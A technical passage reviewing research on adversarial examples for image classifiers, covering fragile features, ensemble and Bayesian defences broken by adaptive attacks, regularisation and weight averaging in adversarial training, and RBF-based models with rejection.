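For example, suppose images of one class are brighter than mid-grey by 0.01 per pixel on average, images of the other class are darker by the same amount, and each pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. No single pixel reveals the class, but the noise in the average of 784 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.0036, so overall brightness identifies the class 99.7% of the time. An attacker can reverse the difference by moving every pixel 0.02 towards the other class, which is about five steps on the 0–255 scale. Scaled as above, the feature's average agreement with the label then falls from 0.94 to −0.94. Many tiny changes add up, as in the linear explanation, but the model has not overfitted. A model trained on a fresh sample of these images would learn the same feature and be vulnerable to the same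 attack.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on images with apparently wrong labels. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the result might look like an ordinary photograph of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unperturbed test images with their correct labels.

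| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Test accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. In that version, every dog, for example, is labeled "cat", so a network that learned the features people see would call every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, more than four times the rate of guessing, and it could only have learned the right answers from the perturbations. In the random version, a little information about the target class can also leak through robust features. Gabriel Goh found that this leak accounts for a small amount of the accuracy.

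The same data help explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had made with a 50-layer network. When the same designs received standard training instead, the 50-layer network's adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that had learned most from those images. This fits the idea that transfer depends on shared fragile features, though five designs are a small sample.

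In a further experiment they removed the fragile features from the training set. To rebuild each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Standard training on the rebuilt images gave a network with good accuracy both on clean test images and under attack. Training on images rebuilt using a standard network gave almost no robustness. A network can therefore become robust without any change to its architecture or training objective, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that these models are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. However, the result is not evidence for generic regularisation, because the rebuilt images came from a network that had been trained against an attacker.

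Not all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer and that a new network cannot learn to classify from, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist. The boundary tilting of Tanay and Griffin is a natural candidate, since their thin directions may carry no information about the class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap.

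If fragile features raise clean accuracy, there is no reason to expect a method designed only to improve clean accuracy to discard them. This applies to dropout and pretraining, and especially to averaging, which removes what the models learned separately and keeps what they learned in common. In the linear example, the shared weights of 0.04 might reflect such features. Averaging would then make the ensemble more accurate by removing the noise around those weights, but leave it almost as easy to attack.

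### Combining defences and forcing diversity

One response is to build an ensemble from models deliberately made to differ. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) examined three defences of this general kind in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, using attacks designed for each. Of 100 test images per dataset, they attacked those that the model classified correctly.

The defense closest to ordinary model averaging was an ensemble of specialists, tested on MNIST. One network classified images among all ten digits, and each of the others used either a subset of digits that attacks often confuse or the remaining digits. The designers expected that no perturbation could fool them all. An attack by He and colleagues minimised the sum of the relevant networks' losses, which produced perturbed images that all of those networks assigned to the same wrong digit. The attack succeeded on every image. Its perturbations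 had an average ℓ2 length of 2.50, 81% longer than for a single classifier, so the ensemble measurably improved robustness, but people could still read the digits easily.

Their second case combined two ways of simplifying an image, reducing its colour depth and smoothing it, and flagged inputs on which the network's outputs disagreed. The attack again succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the combination was easier to beat than colour reduction alone, with an average distortion of 0.60 instead of 0.95. For the third case, they joined three unrelated detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. This raised the distortion needed from 0.11 to 0.18, which, spread evenly, is still less than one step per colour value on the 0–255 scale. Examples made to evade either of two detectors that were themselves neural networks also evaded the third, based on the density of hidden features,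 more than 90% of the time, but the rate in the opposite direction was only about 20%. An attacker who knows all the detectors doesn't need to rely on this kind of transfer.

During training, Pang and colleagues penalised networks for distributing probability among the wrong classes in the same way, but left each network free to give the correct class the highest probability. To measure how much the networks differed on each training image, they removed the true class from every network's output, scaled the remaining vector to length 1, and calculated the volume that these vectors span. The volume is 1 when the vectors are at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide. For an image of a dog, one network might give its remaining probability to car, frog and ship, and another to plane, truck and cat. A perturbation that pushes the first network towards "frog" should then be less likely to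 push the second towards it too.

Their training objective was

sum of the networks' losses − α · H − β · log(D)

where D is the squared volume and H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the ensemble is less certain. The entropy term is necessary because without it each network's best output is a probability of 1 for the true class, which leaves nothing to diversify. With three networks on CIFAR-10, they reported:

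| Training | Clean error | Accuracy under ten-step PGD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra terms | 6.78% | 23.4% |
| Entropy term only (α = 2) | 6.74% | 43.2% |
| Entropy and diversity terms (α = 2, β = 0.5) | 6.56% | 48.4% |

Most of the apparent gain came from the entropy term, which rewards less confident predictions but does not directly reward differences between the networks. Pang and colleagues found that it also made the networks more diverse, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from lower confidence and how much from diversity.

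Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ten steps were too few for the attack to finish. Using the published networks and the same budget, they made each PGD step three times as large, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. They then used an attack that starts from a heavily perturbed, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating it a few times on the images still classified correctly reduced accuracy to 0%. The penalty had made adversarial examples harder for a short attack to find, but every image still had one within this budget.

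Two other ensembles with deliberately varied members did little better against attacks by Tramèr and colleagues. One gave each network a different yes-or-no task, such as separating a random five of the ten classes from the rest, and combined the answers like an error-correcting code. Its designers had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues removed a numerically unstable step from the gradient calculation and reduced the accuracy to below 5%. The other ensemble took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. PGD on the average of the three outputs reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at the same ε.

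Another type of ensemble gives each member a differently transformed copy of the image. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested such a defence with adaptive attacks and concluded that it does not provide the expected robustness. *CARE* (2024) still considers it unclear whether ensembles make security systems more robust, and calls for systematic tests.

### An ensemble inside one network

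Fort and Lakshminarayanan made the most ambitious recent claim for an ensemble, which they build from a single network. Their defence copies an image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, adds random noise, small shifts and colour changes to each copy, and feeds all the copies to the network at once. It then takes a prediction from each of several intermediate layers as well as the last. They had found that when an attack makes the full network classify a dog as a car, the features in earlier layers still mostly indicate a dog.

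They combined these predictions with a rule called CrossMax instead of averaging them, because an attacker can drive one predictor's score for the wrong class so high that it dominates an average. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. It then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that any predictor now gives that class. Finally, it takes the median score for each class or, for layers of the same network, a score of fixed rank such as the third-highest, so a single extreme prediction has little effect. The idea comes from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

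"Ensemble everything everywhere" reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. These results would have put an ensemble on a par with the best adversarially trained models. The paper also showed that perturbations against its network looked like the target class to a person, and suggested that networks with this property will be robust.

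In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the published code and confirmed most of the reported robustness under AutoAttack. But when they plotted the loss around an image, they found a surface full of spikes, on which a gradient attack easily gets stuck. They then built a stronger attack step by step, at 8/255 on 100 test images:

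| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that uses a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average while searching for perturbations, then testing those perturbations on the real defence. CrossMax had hidden the gradient, but the perturbations that fooled the average mostly fooled CrossMax too. Some perturbations against the network still looked meaningful to people, so perturbations that look meaningful don't prove that a network is robust.

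The figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from only 100 images. Fort also found that an earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations far beyond the budget. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models behind the 72% claim, or those with added adversarial training, because neither was public. The remaining 11% to 14% may reflect a limit of the attack or a little real robustness, since a standard network scores about zero at this budget.

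### Bayesian averaging

Bayesian averaging replaces a handful of trained networks with, in principle, every possible setting of the weights. It gives each setting a weight according to its posterior probability, which combines how plausible the setting was beforehand with how well it fits the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers average predictions over samples from an approximate posterior. Monte Carlo dropout is one rough way to draw these samples.

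There is a theoretical reason to expect more protection from averaging over a Bayesian posterior than from averaging over twelve random seeds. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), Carbone, Wicker and colleagues considered data that lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. Such data don't determine how a network should behave in directions that leave the surface. A single network has some arbitrary slope in those directions, and an attacker can follow it. Carbone and colleagues proved that in the limit of unlimited data and a very large network, these slopes cancel when averaged over the posterior, so a gradient attack has no slope to follow. Their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST supported this.

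In the two-feature example of boundary tilting, if x₂ is exactly zero in all the training data, a weight of +100 on it fits as well as a weight of −100. If the prior favours neither sign, the posterior gives both weights equal probability, and averaging cancels the tilt. But if x₂ predicts the class even faintly, the data favour one sign, and averaging preserves it. Bayesian averaging should therefore remove the arbitrary tilts that Tanay and Griffin describe, but not reliance on the fragile but predictive features in Ilyas and colleagues' work.

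Bayesian networks have not resisted attack well in practical tests. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues attacked networks trained with leading approximate methods and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes much closer to the true posterior. Fairly simple attacks made all of them misclassify, and attacks also defeated detectors of adversarial examples that relied on the networks' uncertainty. Feng and colleagues attributed earlier reports of robustness partly to conceptual and experimental errors. Their results don't contradict the theorem, which holds only in a limit that no real network reaches, but they show that it offers little protection to the Bayesian networks people can train.

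## Generic regularisers combined with adversarial training

A regulariser helps a network generalise only at the task set by the training objective. In adversarial training, that task is classifying perturbed images, so a regulariser directly affects robust accuracy. It can also help more, because adversarially trained networks overfit much more than other networks do.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

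In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training a wide residual network for 200 passes through the data. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes. Shortly after the first reduction, the network's error on test images under ten-step PGD (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255) fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while error on the perturbed training images kept falling, a pattern they named robust overfitting. Clean test error improved slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so clean accuracy alone would have given no reason to stop training.

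The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In robust overfitting, the network withstands the attack on its training images and fails only on new ones, whereas the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training comes from a weak attack. Larger networks also overfit in this way. Doubling the width lowered the best error to 41.8% and the final error to 48.8%, but left a gap of seven points between them.

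The simplest remedy is early stopping. The trainer sets aside some training images, measures robust accuracy on them after each pass over the rest, and keeps the weights from the best pass. With 1,000 such images and a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, Rice and colleagues reached 46.9% robust error, close to the 46.7% they would have reached by choosing the best pass on the test set.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress since 2017. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack, had a reported robust error of 43.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% under the same attack. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) stopped both methods early and used stronger attacks, and found TRADES about one point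 ahead.

### Penalties, augmentation and dropout

Rice and colleagues then tried other remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network. Besides L1 and L2 penalties they tested cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They also added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, with labels supplied by a standard classifier. For each method they searched for the best setting:

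| Remedy | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| L1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| L2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

A second table in the paper gives the final figure for the L2 penalty as 51.4%. No remedy used for the full length of training beat early stopping. Weak penalties did not remove the overfitting, and strong ones removed it only by preventing the network from fitting the training images. When Rice and colleagues combined each remedy with early stopping, only the extra images gave a clear improvement.

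The usual adversarial training recipe already contains two generic regularisers, mild L2 weight decay and random cropping, and removing either lowers robust accuracy substantially. When Gowal and colleagues removed weight decay from a wide residual network, robust accuracy fell by 5.06 points from about 50.8%, even with early stopping. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture with TRADES and measured 42.27% robust accuracy without augmentation. Padding each image by four pixels and cutting out a random 32 × 32 piece raised this to 53.66%. The comparison by Rice and colleagues therefore shows only that adding more regularisation to a good recipe helps little.

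There is less evidence on dropout. Rice and colleagues left it out of their comparison. It reduced overfitting in experiments by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, but it is unclear how much robust accuracy it adds when a training recipe already includes weight decay, cropping and early stopping.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps two copies of the network. Training adjusts the first copy, θ, in the usual way. After each step, the trainer moves the second copy, θ′, slightly towards the first:

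θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Training uses only θ to generate attacks and compute gradients, so the method needs no extra gradient calculations. The finished model uses θ′. With τ = 0.999, each step contributes one thousandth of the new average, so θ′ mostly reflects about the last thousand steps. For CIFAR-10 in batches of 512 images, that is about ten passes through the data.

Gowal and colleagues found that weight averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 percentage points when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.73 points when they added 500,000 extra images. The 1.41-point gain was slightly larger than the gain from TRADES. The averaged network also stayed close to its best accuracy for about 25 passes through the training data, so the exact stopping point matters less.

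Rebuffi and colleagues found much larger gains with some kinds of augmentation. Their best was CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another. All the figures below are for the same architecture at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, under a set of attacks that includes most of AutoAttack's gradient attacks:

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
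| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

CutMix beat cropping only when combined with averaging. On its own it was slightly worse, which fits the earlier failures to improve adversarial training with augmentation. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that the quality of an average depends on the snapshots in it. With cropping alone, the snapshots deteriorate through robust overfitting, so a long average includes many bad ones. The best τ in that case was 0.9925, which covers only about 130 steps. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level late in training, and longer averages always did better. The first row of the table doesn't fit this explanation well, because overfitting should be worst without any augmentation, yet averaging gained 7.5 points there.

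Rebuffi and colleagues also compared three snapshots from a single CutMix run. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Combining them can therefore correct many individual mistakes, as an ensemble does on ordinary data. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks gave 56.35% robust accuracy, 3.82 points more than one network, and weight averaging within one run did even better. They argue that weight averaging imitates an ensemble because adversarially trained networks are locally close to linear. Strictly, this requires the outputs to be nearly linear in the weights, which does not follow from their being nearly linear in the input.

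Weight averaging does not fully prevent robust overfitting. In 2021, Chen and colleagues combined it with distillation, in which a network learns to match the outputs of other trained networks. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), this combination almost closed the gap between the best and the final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but left a large gap on SVHN. The paper also reports that well-tuned distillation can reduce robust overfitting without averaging. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) trains a student network to agree with a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's own. Student and teacher had almost the same gap between training and test robustness, so the paper attributes the benefit mainly to the agreement term in the loss. Averaging may still have helped indirectly, since the student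 learned from an averaged network.

The benefit also depends on the attack used in training. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that weight averaging fails when the training examples come from one-step FGSM, and suggests that weak adversarial examples produce misleading updates, which the average accumulates. The proposed fix is to skip averaging whenever the current adversarial examples are of poor quality.

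Weight averaging is common in standard training, where it improves clean accuracy, but without adversarial training it is unlikely to give much protection against adversarial examples. If a weight average resembles an ensemble of snapshots from one run, those snapshots are even more alike than the twelve separately seeded networks from 2014, and averaging those networks' predictions did not help.

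### Flat minima

A popular explanation for these gains is that the final weights lie in a flatter region of the loss. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its training loss is 100w², a steep valley with its lowest point at w = 0, where training ends. The loss on new images is slightly different because the images are different. If it is the same valley shifted by 0.1, the test loss at w = 0 is 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the valley were w² instead, the same shift would give a test loss of only 0.01. The loss should therefore rise less between training and test when the weights are in a flat region. Averaging tends to produce such weights because training steps bounce between the sides of a valley, and their average lies nearer the middle.

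To test this for adversarial training, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much the loss under attack rises when the weights change at random:

average over ν of [ max over δ of J(w + ν, x + δ, y) ] − max over δ of J(w, x + δ, y)

Here w stands for the weights, ν is a random change to them, and δ is a perturbation of the image within the budget. They computed new adversarial examples for each changed set of weights, because examples made for the old weights would underestimate the loss. They also limited the size of ν in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. Otherwise the measure would depend on the scale of the weights, which can change without affecting any prediction. One common measure of curvature was 1,990 for their baseline network, but rescaling the weights changed it to 505 or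 7,936.

Across many CIFAR-10 networks, those whose loss was flatter around the trained weights tended to have lower loss under attack on test images. The loss around the weights became sharper as robust overfitting set in, so early stopping selects a flatter point. Weight decay, extra unlabelled images and several variants of adversarial training were also associated with flatter minima. Flatness was more strongly related to loss under attack when it was measured with random changes to the weights than with worst-case changes.

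This is a correlation, and extra images, for example, could improve both robustness and flatness without one causing the other. Adversarial weight perturbation comes closer to testing causation, because it trains the network against small harmful changes to its weights as well as to its images. It reduces robust overfitting and improves robustness, but Stutz and colleagues note that it still needs early stopping. They also found that loss and accuracy under attack can diverge. The test loss of an overfitted network reached about 4, compared with 2.3 for a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability, because the network assigned very high probabilities to wrong classes. Training with softened or partly wrong labels lowered this loss without a similar improvement in robust accuracy.

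### Adaptive weight decay

Ordinary weight decay uses one coefficient λ throughout training. At each step the loss pulls the weights w in one direction with the strength of its gradient, ‖∇‖, and the penalty pulls them towards zero with strength λ‖w‖. The balance between the two shifts as the gradient and the weights change. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) keep the balance fixed by recalculating the coefficient at every step t:

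λₜ = c · ‖∇ₜ‖ / ‖wₜ‖

They then smooth λₜ by adding nine tenths of its new value to one tenth of the previous average. Their best setting for CIFAR-10 was c = 0.022, which makes the penalty's gradient about 2.2% as large as the loss gradient. For example, if the loss gradient has a norm of 0.5 and the weights have a norm of 10, λₜ is 0.0011. The penalty strengthens as the loss gradient grows and weakens as it shrinks.

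With seven-step PGD training and early stopping, this improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 over the best fixed coefficient, from 45.19% to 50.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.53% to 27.15% on CIFAR-100. On four other datasets the gains ranged from 0.5 to 6.9 points. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 84.31% to 87.08%. The weight norm fell to a fifth of its previous value.

The CIFAR-10 gain looks less impressive next to the 50.8% that Gowal and colleagues reached with the same architecture, a fixed coefficient and attacks of similar strength. Ghiasi and colleagues used fewer attack steps in training, held back a tenth of the training images and lowered the learning rate along a smooth curve. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, the smooth curve alone reduced robust accuracy by about three points. Adaptive decay may therefore have made up for a weaker training recipe, and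 these results do not show whether it would improve a stronger one.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

For a linear classifier, the adversarial training loss already includes the attacker's worst effect, which is ε‖w‖₁ for an ℓ∞ attack. An extra penalty can still matter when training data are scarce, because many different weight vectors then fit the perturbed examples and the penalty determines which one training selects. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, worked out which penalty is best in a simplified setting. Each example has d independent, normally distributed features and a label determined by a hidden linear rule, sometimes with noise. The number of examples n and the number of features d both grow without limit at a fixed ratio.

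In this limit, the trained classifier's robust error converges to a fixed value that can be calculated without training a classifier. For an ℓ∞ attack, this error depends on how well the learned weights align with the hidden rule and on the weights' ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the calculations.

One study compared penalties of the form |w₁|ʳ + … + |w_d|ʳ, where r = 1 gives an L1 penalty and r = 2 an L2 penalty, using the best coefficient for each. Against ℓ∞ attacks, L1 did better than L2 when the attack budget ε was large and there were few training examples. With as many training examples as features, the best r fell smoothly from 2 to 1 as ε grew, so a penalty between L1 and L2 did better than either at intermediate ε.

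The change makes sense because robust error has two parts. One is ordinary error, which L2 reduces best on data of this kind. The other comes from correctly classified examples that are close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across. An L1 penalty limits this second part, which matters more as ε grows. The advantage of L1 is partly theoretical, though, because when examples are extremely scarce, every classifier is close to the 50% error of guessing and there is little accuracy to protect.

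Deep networks do not follow the same rule in any simple way. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues the attack was also ℓ∞, yet the lowest robust error was 48.6% with the L1 penalty and 46.4% with L2. They penalised every layer, not only the one that acts on pixels. Vilucchio and colleagues leave nonlinear models to future work.

### The gains in proportion

Gowal and colleagues used the same architecture and attacks throughout, so their measurements of these effects can be compared directly. After standard training, a wide residual network has close to 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adversarial training without weight decay gives about 46%, weight decay brings this to 51%, and weight averaging brings it to 52%. Adding 500,000 extra images, along with both regularisers, gives 59%. A weaker training attack, with one step instead of ten, gave only 33.5%.

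Combining these methods with a much larger network produced the CIFAR-10 records of the time. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.88% with it. A year later, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% without extra data by using CutMix and weight averaging. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports 63.58% after adding synthetic images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Synthetic images can therefore provide much of the benefit of extra real ones. By 2024, the best adversarially trained models had passed 70%.

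On ImageNet at 4/255, the best network Rice and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 37.3%. ΔCLIP's 60.0% is more than 20 points higher, but the two networks differ in size and were tested with different attacks, so the gap does not measure the effect of extra data alone.

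## RBF networks and other models based on distance

The second half of the 2014 claim concerns the model itself, and its example of a model that can resist is the RBF network.

### Units that respond near a centre

A linear unit computes w·x + b, so its output keeps growing as the input moves further in the direction of its weights. An RBF unit responds to the distance between the input and a learned centre μ:

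exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

The output is 1 at the centre, μ, and falls towards 0 in every direction, faster if β is large. Goodfellow and colleagues write the formula as exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)), with a matrix β and no minus sign. This output falls with distance only if β is negative definite, meaning the exponent is negative everywhere except at μ. If β were positive definite, the output, which is meant to be a probability, would be greater than 1 everywhere except at μ.

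For example, suppose there is a single feature x, and the examples of a class cluster around x = 1. A linear unit might compute the score 4x − 2 and turn it into a probability as logistic regression does. An RBF unit with its centre at 1 and β = 1 responds very differently:

| x | Linear score | Linear unit's probability | RBF unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
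| 2 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 18 | almost 1 | 0.0000001 |

At x = 5, far from every example, the linear unit outputs a probability close to 1 that the class is present, while the RBF unit outputs a value close to 0.

Many small changes add up in an RBF unit too. If an attacker moves each of 784 pixels away from the centre by 0.25, the squared distance grows by at least 49, but this can only lower the unit's output. To get a high output for a wrong class, the attacker has to bring the image close to that class's centre.

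This affects the network's confidence more than its decisions. Suppose each class has one RBF unit and all units have the same β. The nearest centre then wins, and the logarithm of the ratio between the outputs of two classes is

β(‖x − μ₂‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖²) = 2β(μ₁ − μ₂)·x + constant

The squared terms in x cancel, so the boundary between the two classes is flat. The network makes the same decisions as a linear classifier whose weights point from one centre to the other. If the centres are the class means, this is the classifier that Galloway, Taylor and Moussa tested on 3s and 7s, so replacing its linear score with two RBF units would not change any labels. The boundary curves only if the units differ in width or if a class has several of them.

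### Unsure when wrong

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST with FGSM at ε = 0.25. The network misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network and 99.9% for softmax regression. Its average confidence was 1.2% on these mistakes and 60.6% on clean digits. They called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples", but only in the sense that the networks have low confidence when fooled. They don't report the network's error on clean digits, so we can't tell how many of its mistakes the attack caused.

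If all the units have the same width, the drop in confidence from 60.6% to 1.2% corresponds to a rise in β‖x − μ‖² from 0.5 to 4.4. The misclassified images were therefore roughly three times as far from the winning centre as clean images are.

FGSM is poorly suited to making an RBF network confidently wrong. If the loss depends mainly on the unit for the correct class, increasing the loss moves the image away from that class's centre and doesn't necessarily move it closer to another. A better attack would take many small steps towards the centre of a wrong class, but the 2014 paper reports no such attack.

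The gradient can also disappear. The slope of an RBF unit is proportional to its output, and in the example above the slope is below one millionth at x = 5. FGSM can work with a tiny gradient because it uses only the sign. But ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds e⁻¹¹⁰ to zero, which has no sign. An attacker can avoid this by working with the distance itself instead of its exponential. Without such precautions, a test may overstate how well an RBF network resists adversarial examples.

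The network did even better on the images of pure Gaussian noise that fooled the maxout network. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, to several models and again counted any probability above 50% as an error:

| Model | Error on noise images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate output for each class | 68% | 87.9% |
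| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none wrong |

Part of the difference comes from the output layer. A softmax forces the ten probabilities to sum to 1, so the model cannot reject every digit. Giving the maxout network a separate output for each class lowered its error by about 30 percentage points without any RBF units. The test is also easy for a model based on distance. The ℓ2 distance from a blank image is about 28 for a typical noise image and about 12 for a digit with 150 ink pixels, so the noise lies far from any plausible centre.

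*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 proof by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that RBF networks in general have low confidence far from all their centres. Every RBF output approaches zero there, so the classes receive nearly equal scores and the softmax gives them nearly equal probabilities, about 10% each with ten classes. Because the theorem applies to inputs far from the centres and most adversarial examples are close to real images, it explains the result on noise much better than it explains resistance to small perturbations.

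### RBF layers on deep networks

A shallow RBF network compares whole images pixel by pixel, so it treats a digit shifted by a few pixels as far from the original. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that RBF units generalise poorly for this reason. An obvious remedy is to put RBF units after an ordinary deep network that extracts features.

Vidnerová and Neruda, in *Deep Networks with RBF Layers to Prevent Adversarial Examples*, did this with 30 fully connected and 30 convolutional networks that they had already trained on MNIST. They added an RBF network with randomly placed centres to each one and retrained the whole for three passes through the data. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at ε = 0.3:

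| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under FGSM | Range over 30 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 98.35% | 1.95% | 1.30–2.86% |
| Fully connected + RBF, β = 2 | 98.19% | 89.21% | 66.28–94.83% |
| Fully connected + RBF, β = 5 | 97.64% | 69.47% | 13.01–81.95% |
| Convolutional | 98.97% | 8.49% | 3.11–16.43% |
| Convolutional + RBF, β = 2 | 98.85% | 74.57% | 53.07–84.67% |

With β = 0.01, the fully connected networks had only 2.56% accuracy under attack, so adding a layer and retraining does not help by itself. Accuracy under attack depends heavily on β, and even at the best setting it varied by almost 30 percentage points between networks that differed only in their random choices.

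These gains are hard to interpret because FGSM was the only attack. An RBF layer has a steep slope at some distances and almost none at others, which makes gradient masking likely. It is also surprising that only three passes of retraining on clean digits raised robust accuracy from 2% to 89%. Vidnerová and Neruda could have tested for masking by using PGD, or by attacking each original network and giving the perturbed images to its RBF version. They report neither test, nor any attack designed for the RBF layer.

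### Refusing to answer

A network that has low confidence on adversarial examples could be set to reject them. In the 2014 experiment, a strict confidence threshold would also have rejected many clean digits, because the average confidence on those was only 60.6%.

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) developed the idea in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*. A small convolutional network turns an image x into features f(x), and each class k has its own distance from them:

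dₖ(x) = ‖Aₖᵀf(x) + bₖ‖ₚᵖ

Aₖ and bₖ are learned, and p is 1 or 2 depending on the norm. The network assigns the image to the class with the smallest distance, but rejects it if that distance exceeds a threshold T. Each class therefore has a limited region, and the space between regions belongs to no class. If two regions are balls of radius 2 with centres 7 apart, an attacker has to cross a gap of at least 3 to get from one to the other.

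Training minimises, for each image with the correct class y,

d_y + Σ over the other classes j of max(0, λ − dⱼ)

The first term pulls the image towards its own class, and the second pushes it away from each wrong class until the distance reaches λ. With λ = 10, a distance of 2 to the correct class, and distances of 4 and 15 to two wrong ones, the loss is 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. The loss uses the distances directly, so its gradient doesn't fade as the exponential's does. Without rejection, the best of these networks reached 99.23% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary convolutional network with the same feature extractor.

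Habib Zadeh and colleagues then chose thresholds that lowered accuracy on clean images to 98% or 95%, and attacked the first 100 test images. For every image they tried to reach each of the nine wrong labels. The first two columns of figures below give the average number of labels reached. The last gives the average distortion per pixel in the images that succeeded under the L-BFGS attack, the search for small perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues had used. "Noise" means that training added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2:

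| Network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Distortion under L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.049 |
| Convolutional, noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 0.075 |
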